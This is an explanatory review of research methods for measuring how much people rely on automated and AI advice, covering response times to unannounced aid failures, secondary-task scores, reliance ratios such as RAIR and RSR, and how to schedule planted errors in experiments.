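# Measuring human reliance on AI advice through response times to unannounced errors and secondary-task performance

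## What reliance is and why it has to be inferred

Reliance on an automated aid means acting on the assumption that the aid is right, without checking. The methods for measuring it come largely from early-1990s research on how pilots monitor automated flight decks, and the question of reliance now also arises when people take advice from AI systems. Checking leaves little trace in finished work because it mostly consists of where people look and what they think about. Researchers therefore infer reliance from how long a user takes to respond when the aid fails without warning, and from how well the user does another task while using the aid.

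Anna and Ben are operators at a waterworks. Each has a pump to watch, a stack of maintenance reports to write up, and software that sounds an alarm when the pump's pressure leaves its safe range. The software is right 95 per cent of the time. Anna still glances at the pressure gauge every few seconds, while Ben looks at it only when the alarm sounds. All morning the software makes no error, both operators answer every alarm, and their pump logs are identical. Then the pressure drops and no alarm sounds. Anna shuts her pump down within ten seconds, and Ben finds out four minutes later. Until then, a supervisor could not have told from the logs which operator was checking the gauge between alarms, although Ben had written up more reports, which might have been a hint.

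### Errors of the aid and responses to them

The software in this example is an aid, meaning an automated or AI system that gives alerts, recommendations or finished work to a user, who can check or override it. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses signal detection theory, a framework for decisions about whether something is present, to describe two errors an alerting aid can make. In an automation miss, the aid gives no alert when there is something to report. In an automation false alarm, it gives an alert when there is nothing to report. Designers can usually make one error less common, but the other more common, by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds.

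Ben's trouble began with an automation miss. It was also a silent failure, a wider term for any error or breakdown of the aid that the user isn't alerted to, including a wrong recommendation in the same format as the correct ones. Silent failures can last a long time. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

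The basic distinction in how users respond to an aid is between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert or recommendation when the aid gives one. In research on alarms, reliance has the narrower meaning of not checking while the aid is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction after an experiment in which students sorted visual signals with the help of a two-state warning indicator, in a task resembling the control of a production plant. The students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless warnings to the end. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed this suggestion into a general analysis of how people respond to warnings.

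There is a good reason to keep the two apart, which is that they depend on different facts about the aid. When an alarm sounds, a sensible user wants to know what share of alarms are genuine:

genuine alarms ÷ (genuine alarms + false alarms)

When the aid is silent, what matters is the share of silences in which nothing is wrong:

justified silences ÷ (justified silences + misses)

An aid's overall accuracy can hide a large difference between the reliability of its alarms and that of its silences. Dixon and colleagues built two aids that were each right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60 per cent. The first announced all 40 real failures but added 32 false alarms, so its silences were always correct but only 56 per cent of its alarms (40 of 72) were genuine. The second gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so its alarms were always genuine but only 56 per cent of its silences were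 correct.

People who comply with an alarm aren't always trusting it blindly. Anna complies with every alarm, but she has usually seen the gauge already. Outside alarm research, "reliance" has a broader meaning and covers any action taken on an aid's output without checking it, including accepting a recommendation without reading it.

Two further terms imply a judgement that reliance does not. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performs badly as a result. Because of the third element, researchers can diagnose complacency only after an error, so they define it partly by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular. Under that definition,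 Ben was not complacent at eleven o'clock but became complacent at noon, even though his behaviour had not changed.

Automation bias, the companion term from research on decision aids, covers errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The second view is more useful for measurement because it points to something that happens before the error, while the aid is still right.

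Any claim that a user responded late also needs a comparison, usually with the unaided baseline, which is the performance of people who face the same events without the aid. Ben took four minutes to respond and Anna took ten seconds, but if operators with no alarm also took four minutes, the aid had not made anyone less watchful. In one study that Merritt and colleagues review, people caught more of the aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

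### The attention argument

Both indirect measures assume that a person has limited attention and that checking the evidence behind the aid uses some of it. Someone who relies on the aid checks less often, so they tend to discover a silent failure later and have more attention left for other work in the meantime. The first measure is detection latency, the time from when a failure could first be noticed to the user's first corrective response. The second is performance on the other work, called the secondary task.

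How often a user checks the gauge affects both how soon they find a failure and how much time they spend looking. Suppose they look once every T seconds and each look takes d seconds. If a failure begins at a random moment and stays visible, the average wait until the next look is about T/2 seconds, and looking takes up a share d/T of the user's time. If each look takes one second, a user who looks every 5 seconds finds a failure after 2.5 seconds on average and spends 20 per cent of the time looking. At one look a minute, the average wait is 30 seconds and looking takes under 2 per cent of the time. At one look every two minutes, the average wait is a minute and looking takes under 1 per cent.

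The two measures are therefore sensitive to different changes in how often a user checks. Going from a look every 5 seconds to one a minute frees a lot of attention, which should improve performance on the secondary task. Going from one look a minute to one every two minutes frees almost no attention but doubles the expected latency. A single fast response is weak evidence of how often someone checks, because a user who looks every two minutes may happen to look just as the failure starts. Real users also don't look at fixed intervals, and they need time to understand what they see and to act on it.

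The inference from either measure back to reliance holds only under certain assumptions.

The aided task and the other work have to compete for attention. If Ben had no reports to write, he would have little reason to leave the gauge alone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Merritt and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments, including a 1993 flight simulation in which the aid's reliability affected how well people monitored it only when they had other tasks to do. Finding no sign of reliance in a single-task study is therefore weak evidence about how the same people would behave on a busy day.

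The failure also has to be visible to someone who looks. If the evidence is ambiguous, a user can check constantly and still respond late because the judgement is difficult. Looking in the right direction may not be enough. Merritt and colleagues report two failed attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, and conclude that where attention goes matters as well as where the eyes point.

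Finally, the user has to be trying at both tasks. A bored operator may miss the failure and write no reports. Late detection fits reliance quite well if the user is doing good work on the other task, but if that work is also poor, the delay could equally mean fatigue, overload or indifference. This is the main reason for taking both measures in the same study.

Dixon and colleagues applied this argument in their experiment. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge, which the researchers had made hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range. One group had no aid. The others had a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect, if any. They also told participants to give both tasks equal priority and paid bonuses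 for performance. The researchers scored the joystick task only in the seconds before any failure or alert, to see how much attention people gave the gauge while the aid was silent.

People with an imperfect aid tracked worse than people with no aid. Mean tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the one prone to false alarms, though the difference between those two was not statistically reliable. The attention argument predicts the miss-prone result, since users who expect misses have to keep checking the gauge. The comparison is loose, though, because the statistical test pooled both imperfect aids against the unaided group, and the report gives no direct test of the miss-prone aid against the perfect one on this task. The false-alarm result is more surprising, because that aid never missed a failure and its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm.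 Yet they tracked clearly worse than users of the perfect aid, even on trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing went wrong. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, and that the two are not fully independent. One of their several explanations is that false alarms are conspicuous and may damage a user's opinion of the aid as a whole. With about eight people in each group, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

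### Why agreement is not enough

When a user agrees with correct advice, they may have accepted it unchecked, or they may have looked at the evidence and reached the same answer. Counting how often the user does what the aid recommends would be a much simpler measure, but it would not distinguish between these cases. A careful and competent user will nearly always agree with an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time.

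In Dixon and colleagues' data, agreement rates did not reflect a fourfold difference in how long two groups of users took to act on a true alert. Users of the perfect aid agreed with 96 per cent of its correct alerts and responded to them in 0.41 seconds on average. Users of the aid prone to false alarms agreed with 93 per cent but took 1.69 seconds. People with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. Dixon and colleagues interpret the delay as double-checking, meaning that users went back to the gauge before they agreed. Some of it may have been hesitation, a possibility the researchers raise when they mention confusion.

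Research on AI assistance has the same problem. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who monitored drones with the help of AI-suggested alarms. They argue that a measure based only on task outcomes can miss whether users properly verify what the AI tells them. They recorded eye movements instead, and found that gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance.

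Agreement with wrong advice is better evidence of reliance, because an independent judgement would usually have differed, but it is not proof. Users of the aid prone to false alarms agreed with 35 per cent of its false alarms, yet their slow responses suggest that they were double-checking. The gauge was hard to read, so some of them may have checked it, misread it and agreed. Agreement with a wrong answer shows that checking failed or did not happen, and more information is needed to tell which.

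### Reliance and trust

Lee and See argue that reliance, which is a behaviour, should be kept separate from trust, which is an attitude. They define trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They connect the two through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A slow response to a silent failure therefore does not necessarily show that the user trusted the aid.

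Other factors intervene along that chain. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, contrasts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude with another widely cited definition of trust as an intention. It connects the two by proposing that people weigh the attitude against perceived risk before they form the intention. Under both definitions, trust comes before the act of relying.

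People can also rely on an aid they don't trust. Merritt and colleagues point out that other pressures can pull attention away from an aid even when trust in it is low. Ben may distrust his alarm but still leave the gauge unwatched because his reports are due at noon. His latency would be long and his output of reports high. Both measures would correctly show that he relied on the alarm, but it would be wrong to infer from them that he trusted it.

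Questionnaires have the opposite limitation. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation, and then how often they would monitor it in a series of imagined situations. Their attitudes correlated at −0.42 with complacency in those situations, which is respectable for a short scale. But both measures were self-reported, and Merritt and colleagues note that actual monitoring behaviour, recorded by eye tracking, for example, would be stronger evidence.

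## Choosing an index that fits the kind of advice

An index of reliance that works well for one aid can be useless for another, because what people do when they rely on an aid depends on how it delivers its output. An alarm is silent most of the time, and a user who relies on it doesn't check the gauge during that silence. Some programs recommend a decision on every case, and a user who relies on them accepts the recommendation without examining the case. An autopilot keeps flying until someone takes over, and a pilot who relies on it doesn't monitor it.

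### Alarms that are mostly silent

Users don't have to respond when an alarm is silent, so agreement rates can't measure their reliance on that silence. The evidence has to come from what they do during it, such as how long they take to notice a failure, how many reports they finish as a secondary task, or how often they check the gauge.

The most direct method is to count how often people cross-check, meaning that they look at the raw information to verify what the aid indicates, provided that something records those looks. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang recorded cross-checking by giving 41 students two displays and letting them see only one at a time. On one display, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. The other showed four photographs, and the students had to report a threat if one of them contained a person. Switching displays took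 half a second. An imperfect aid signalled danger on 30 of the 100 ten-second trials and was right on 21. It gave no alert on the other 70 and was right on 59.

Because the computer logged each switch, Schuler and Yang could calculate what they call blind reliance:

silences in which the person neither looked at the photographs nor reported a threat ÷ all silences

Blind reliance rose from 0.44 in the first 25 trials to 0.65 in the last 25. Over the same period the average score for detecting threats barely changed, from 102 to 99 out of 125, so it did not reveal that people were looking less. Tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 out of 250. That fits the attention argument, but tracking also improves with practice, and there was no group without the aid to show by how much. The log of switches made the tracking result much less ambiguous.

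In the last 25 trials, most participants were also far from the mean of 0.65. Of the 41 people, 20 relied blindly on more than 90 per cent of silences, up from 8 at the start, while 6 did so on fewer than 10 per cent.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from earlier experiments and found that people cross-check less as an aid becomes more reliable. Cross-checking fell more steeply with reliability when the aid was silent (slope −0.90) than when it gave an alarm (−0.52), although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It is safer to report results for silences and alarms separately.

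Such a log exists only where looking requires an action. Ben's gauge hangs on the wall, so recording his glances would take an eye tracker. Hiding the gauge behind a button would produce a log, but each look would then take more effort, and he might look less often than he normally does. Access to the evidence also affects how people treat the alarm itself. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants who could not check ignored many alarms when most alarms were false. When participants could check, they left far fewer alarms unanswered.

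### Recommendations given case by case

Suppose the waterworks also gives Anna a program that reads maintenance reports and recommends, for each one, whether to repair the pump or leave it running. Every case now ends in a decision that researchers can compare with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found eight that used each of these measures:

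agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions that at first differed from it

Neither takes account of whether the advice was right. Wrong-advice acceptance does:

wrong-advice acceptance = wrong recommendations adopted ÷ wrong recommendations given

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that measures of this type mix two situations. The user may have given up a correct answer because of the aid, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To separate them, Schemmer and colleagues ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. They then calculate two ratios from the cases in which either the initial answer or the advice was correct, but not both:

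Relative AI Reliance (RAIR) = initial errors corrected after correct advice ÷ initial errors followed by correct advice

Relative Self-Reliance (RSR) = correct initial answers kept against wrong advice ÷ correct initial answers followed by wrong advice

Here is how the counts might look if Anna works through 100 reports and the program is right on 80 of them.

| Program's advice | Anna's initial answer | Cases | Final answer matches the advice |
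|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Her final answer matches the advice in 86 cases, so her agreement fraction is 86 per cent. Her initial answer differed from the advice in 30 cases and she switched in 16 of them, so her switch fraction is 53 per cent. When the advice was correct, she corrected 12 of 20 initial errors, a RAIR of 60 per cent. When the advice was wrong, she kept 6 of 10 correct answers, so her RSR is also 60 per cent. She accepted wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 per cent, but she abandoned a correct answer in only 4 of those 14.

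Many papers would call that 70 per cent Anna's overreliance. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as correct initial answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements, which for her is 4 in 30, or 13 per cent. Two papers could therefore report both figures as the same person's overreliance, so it helps to check the denominators before comparing them.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a user who rejects every recommendation has a perfect RSR but a RAIR of zero. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in data on judgements about art, where the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

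The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates the problem with using RSR alone. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Among those who received no explanation of the advice, RSR was 72 per cent and RAIR was 30 per cent. This means they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28 per cent of the time and a wrong answer for correct advice 30 per cent of the time. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but such similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to change. A second group, who saw the words that had most influenced the program's prediction, switched 39 per cent of the time after correct advice and 31 per cent after wrong advice. This suggests slightly better discrimination, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p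 = 0.05).

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only one ratio would have made the examples look entirely helpful or entirely harmful.

A single score that pools correct and wrong advice can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. That difference was not reliable, so the higher overall score was not evidence that people had become better at catching errors.

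RSR also needs many cases when the aid is good. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time gives five wrong recommendations in 100 cases, and if Anna is right on her own 80 per cent of the time, only about four of those can count towards her RSR. Liu's minimum for reporting a person's ratio is one eligible case, but even with four, one changed answer moves the result by 25 percentage points.

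### The effect of asking for an initial answer

RAIR and RSR require the user to answer before seeing the advice, which may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. If reliance means accepting advice without checking it, a person who has just worked through the case alone can hardly rely on the aid. Anna had to read the maintenance report to give her initial answer, but on a normal afternoon she might have read only the recommendation. The two ratios measure how readily she gives way in a disagreement, not whether she would have examined the case unprompted.

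This worry has only indirect empirical support, from two findings that don't isolate the effect of asking for an initial answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) write in *Does More Advice Help?* that cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that push people to think about a recommendation before accepting it, reduce acceptance of wrong advice but increase rejection of correct advice. Asking for an initial answer demands a similar effort, so it could well have similar effects. Liu also cites a study by Nair and colleagues in which people were less susceptible to misleading advice when they had asked for it.

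This affects how to read the literature, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps. The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and collect one decision, as Lu and colleagues did when they asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from that design, but it is closer to how people use many aids. A study that needs the ratios can randomly assign some participants to give only a final answer. Wrong-advice acceptance can be measured in both groups, so a difference between them would show how much giving an initial answer affected it.

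### Systems that act until someone intervenes

Using an autopilot doesn't produce a series of separate decisions to compare with advice, so the easiest thing to log is how long the user leaves it on. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used this index in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory published as a technical report in 2026. Seventeen Army aviators each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes. In every trial they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation at any time, and received prompts to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

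Ranes and colleagues defined reliance as the time the automation was engaged. By that definition, the aviators relied on it about equally at both levels of reliability. Neither their general propensity to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left it on, but with 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Engagement time is also a poor measure of checking, because an aviator who leaves the automation on gets the same score whether they watch it closely or forget about it.

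A table of behavioural measures in the introduction to the same report defines reliance differently, as making no attempt to override the automation even when it makes mistakes. An aviator who leaves the automation on for nearly the whole trial but steps in at every error relies on it almost completely by the first definition and not at all by the second. Schuler and Yang's blind reliance depends instead on whether the person looked at the evidence. The meaning of "compliance" also varies. Ranes and colleagues use it for switching the automation on after a prompt, whereas Schuler and Yang use it for reporting a threat after an alert.

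Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. They infer this from workload ratings, which did not fall with greater use even though task scores rose by about one point for every 10 per cent increase in use. But an aviator who hands over one of four tasks may put more effort into the other three, and so also report no drop in workload. The researchers recorded eye movements, which might have helped to decide between these explanations, but left them out of the analysis.

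Detection latency suits continuous systems better, because it depends on whether the user was watching. Time engaged is still worth logging alongside it, because a user who had already switched the system off when the failure began was not relying on it, so a fast response from that user does not measure reliance.

Questionnaires can be used with any type of aid, but how closely the answers relate to behaviour varies. Trust ratings did not predict the aviators' use of automation, whereas in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with following its advice, though this accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn that rating scales reduce trust to a simple value that may not capture how it changes over time.

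### When latency and a secondary task repay their cost

The table compares the indices by what they register, what they leave out and what they cost to collect.

| Index | Registers | Leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | How soon the user acts on a silent failure | Why a response was late | High: needs planted failures and many participants |
| Secondary-task score | Attention left over while the aid is working | Whether practice or extra effort raised the score | Moderate: needs a suitable task and a comparison without the aid |
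| Agreement fraction | How often decisions match the advice | Whether the advice was right and whether the user checked | Low |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | Failure to reject wrong advice | Whether the user would have erred alone | Moderate: needs known answers and enough errors |
| Switch fraction | How often advice changes an answer | Whether the change was an improvement | Moderate: needs two answers per case |
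| RAIR and RSR | Corrections accepted and correct answers kept | Whether the user would have examined the case unprompted | Moderate to high: needs two answers per case, known answers and enough errors |
| Cross-checking | Whether the user consulted the evidence | Whether the user understood it | Low with an interface log, high with eye tracking |
| Time engaged | Use of the automation | Whether the user was watching it | Low |
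| Self-report | Attitudes and impressions | What the user did | Low |

Response latency yields little data because researchers can measure it only when the aid fails. If an alarm judges 20 events in a session and is right 95 per cent of the time, each session produces one failure on average, and so at most about one latency measurement. A record of the user's glances would provide data throughout the session. A secondary task also provides data while the aid is right, but researchers need to measure how well people do it without the aid before they can make much of the score.

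Researchers can reasonably look first for an index that is easier to collect. Cross-checking is a good starting point if the interface already records when users open the evidence. Wrong-advice acceptance suits studies where advice comes case by case and the right answers are known, and it requires an initial answer only if the study needs to establish whether the advice changed people's minds. Latency and a secondary task are worth the extra effort when checking leaves no usable log and the user has other work to do, as with a gauge on a wall or an autopilot in a busy cockpit. Latency is also worth collecting when delay causes harm, because a count of detected failures would miss the difference between Anna's ten seconds and Ben's four minutes. If users normally have nothing else to do, researchers should measure latency without a secondary task, because adding one would create the competition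 for attention that it was meant to measure.

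## Designing and placing the unannounced errors

A good aid may run for weeks without a silent failure, so researchers usually script when and how it will fail. The script can affect the results as much as the users do. If a pump alarm fails two minutes into the morning, the operator has had no time to get used to relying on it instead of checking the gauge. If it fails every ten minutes and the operator notices, they will be watching the gauge by lunchtime.

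### How long the aid works well first

Habitual reliance takes time to develop. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation, in four sessions of 30 minutes. They tested participants who tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

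*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults watched four meters, on which 16 malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. In the constant-reliability group, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the people and 9 for the other half. In the variable group, it switched between those two levels from block to block.

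The two groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80 per cent of the failures, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The groups had similar reaction times and similar scores on tracking and fuel management, so the variable group didn't detect more failures by neglecting the other tasks. Within the constant group, people whose aid missed seven malfunctions per block did no better than people whose aid missed two. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, but with about six people in each of those subgroups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

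A failure in the first few minutes may therefore show how people treat an unfamiliar aid rather than one they are used to. Twenty minutes of steady operation was enough in this simulation, but a slower task would probably need more. A study still needs a control group even if participants have practiced the task, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

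Users also need enough evidence to make relying on the aid reasonable. An aid that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of handling 20 events in a row correctly (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, a user would need to see about 300 correct events in a row. Someone who keeps checking after a short warm-up may therefore be responding sensibly to very little data.

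People get tired and bored during a long warm-up. If a participant misses a failure after 50 minutes, they may have come to rely on the alarm, or they may have stopped paying attention to anything. A comparison group that works for 50 minutes without the alarm and then faces the same event helps separate these explanations.

### One failure or many

The first failure is the cleanest test of habitual reliance because nothing in the session has yet given the user a reason to check. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment with a single failure that came either early or late in the session. This design yields only one observation per person. Adding failures yields more data, but users may learn from each one to check, which changes the behaviour the researcher wanted to measure.

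The term "first-failure effect" can cause confusion because a first failure may affect both trust and detection. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, traces the term to Wickens and Xu, who argued that the first failure can reduce trust and reliance more than later ones do. Sanchez describes the evidence as limited, citing Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment for the claim and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu against it. Merlo and colleagues reported a different effect in 2000, that people are worse at detecting the first failure than later ones. Both effects can occur in the same person. For example, Ben may miss the first pressure drop, lose much of his trust in the alarm when he finds out, and catch the next drop.

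The cost of using only one failure is easy to calculate. If a share p of n people detect it, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends on either side of p by approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 24 people and a detection rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Halving the margin to 10 points takes four times as many people, or 96. Comparisons between groups are less precise still, with a margin of 28 points on the difference between two groups of 24 that both detect about half the failures. A study needs roughly 40 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 80 per cent, and over 90 per group to distinguish 50 from 70 per cent.

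Repeated failures improve precision less than the number of responses suggests, because responses from the same person tend to be alike. If each of k people faces m failures, and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same person, the data are worth about as much as this number of independent responses:

k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Twenty-four people who each face eight failures give 192 responses. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would be 7 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between responses from the same person, they are equivalent to about 62 independent responses, and the margin is 12 points. Even an unlimited number of failures per person would only reduce it to about 11. Beyond a handful of failures per person, it is better to recruit more people than to add failures.

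Users learn more from repeated failures when they find out about the ones they miss. In the 1992 experiment, the meter gave feedback when someone responded correctly, but an undetected fault cleared after ten seconds while the green light stayed on. By the end of the tenth block, people had faced 20 failures with the more reliable constant aid and 70 with the less reliable one, yet their detection rate as a group was still low. Sanchez's simulator instead displayed the word "COLLISION" for 15 seconds whenever someone missed an obstacle, and deducted an acre from their harvest. Leaving out such feedback slows learning, but it makes the task less realistic if real users would eventually discover their mistakes, as Ben did.

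One workable compromise is to treat the first failure as a separate outcome and use later failures to study how people adapt. Parasuraman and colleagues did something similar in their 1992 experiment, when they switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes without telling participants, who then had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved after this total failure but didn't reach the level of the variable group. This tested recovery, since everyone had already met many smaller failures.

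Researchers can also get more observations by planting small deviations that require no response. In a separate experiment in the same report, the researchers added slight deviations, such as a slow drift of the target, to whichever task the computer was performing, and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People reported 50 per cent of the deviations in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. The researchers did not ask after every block, so that people wouldn't start looking for deviations. These figures depend on memory as well as attention and provide no response times, so they can supplement a planted failure but not replace it.

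### When the errors come

Two aids with the same number of errors can give users very different experiences. Sanchez tested this with a simulated harvesting vehicle. For an hour, participants kept a drifting square away from the edges of a box while an automated system warned them of deer in the vehicle's path. They could check for deer themselves by holding the space bar, which showed the view outside but kept them from doing the other task. The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was wrong on 11 of them.

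Sixty younger and 60 older adults took part. The errors were spread over the whole hour for a third of them, fell only in the first half for another third, and fell only in the second half for the rest. People with errors throughout the hour checked the view more often overall than people with errors only in the first half, as one would expect if checking declines during a long run without errors. However, the effect of timing also depended on whether the errors were misses or false alarms. Packing the errors closer together did not make people adapt to them any faster.

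Errors in the second half led to lower ratings of trust and of the system's reliability, but participants gave these ratings at the end, soon after the late errors. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, notes that earlier research reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and cites an explanation based on differences in method. A single questionnaire at the end is a poor way to compare timings because the time since the last error differs between the groups.

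The events before an error also affect how people react to it. Sanchez describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators rated their trust in an automatic pump after every trial. A failure that followed a period of reliable operation reduced trust significantly, while one that followed other failures had little effect. During a long series of failures, trust began to rise. If a study contains several failures, the researcher should record how long the aid had been working before each one, because a fifth failure after a minute of normal operation is a different test from one after half an hour.

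The simplest way to place a single failure is to draw a random time for each person within a fixed window, such as minutes 25 to 45, and give the same set of times to the unaided group. If everyone faces the failure at minute 40, and minute 40 is also the busiest part of the task, researchers can't separate the effects of reliance from those of workload. Regular intervals are a bad idea because participants may spot the pattern. Placing a failure immediately after a break is also a bad idea because people are likely to take a fresh look at everything then.

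The drawback of random timing is that users can learn only how often errors occur. Real aids often fail under recognisable conditions. If the sensor behind Ben's alarm tends to freeze, an experienced operator will check the gauge on cold mornings but not in July. A study with random errors could not measure this skill. Researchers who want to know whether users check at the right times can make errors more likely when a visible cue is present, but they then need failures both with and without the cue.

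All of this applies to errors with a clear beginning. An aid that slowly loses accuracy needs a different analysis because its failure has no single starting point.

### Misses, false alarms and wrong recommendations

Researchers should choose the type of error to suit the behaviour they want to measure. A miss tests whether users assume nothing is wrong when the aid gives no alert, and a wrong recommendation tests whether they examine the case themselves. A false alarm tests whether users check before complying, but because the alarm draws their attention, it provides little evidence of whether they would have checked the underlying data unprompted.

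Wickens and colleagues directly compared missing advice with wrong advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process, either with a decision aid or, in a control group, without one. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave incorrect advice. Each person faced only one kind of failure and had seen no failures before it, so neither kind was more expected than the other. The researchers note that earlier comparisons had not achieved this.

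When the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice led to slower responses. A study that measured only response time could therefore underestimate the harm from wrong advice, because a person who quickly accepts a wrong diagnosis has a short response time.

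Mixing types of error in one session makes the results harder to interpret. In Sanchez's study, false alarms made people check more when the system sounded an alarm and less when it was silent, while misses had the opposite effect. A session with equal numbers of both could therefore leave the overall amount of checking unchanged. Sanchez notes that in an earlier experiment by Johnson, a group meant to experience mostly false alarms got a miss as its second error, which disrupted the intended pattern almost immediately. To avoid this, Sanchez gave each person ten errors of one type, then a single error of the other type at the end. The last error can test, for example, whether ten false alarms have left someone unprepared for a miss.

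A fair comparison between false alarms and misses also requires equal numbers of errors and equal penalties. Sanchez criticises a driving study by Lehto and colleagues because its aid without false alarms was about 90 per cent reliable and its aid with many false alarms only about 70 per cent. The difference in behaviour might have come from either the type or the number of errors. In Sanchez's own simulator, participants lost one acre for either missing a deer or swerving for a false alarm. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a way to match the numbers in a mine-detection task. The aid made 17 errors in each block of 100 trials, half of which contained a mine. One version had 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other had 12 false alarms and 5 misses.

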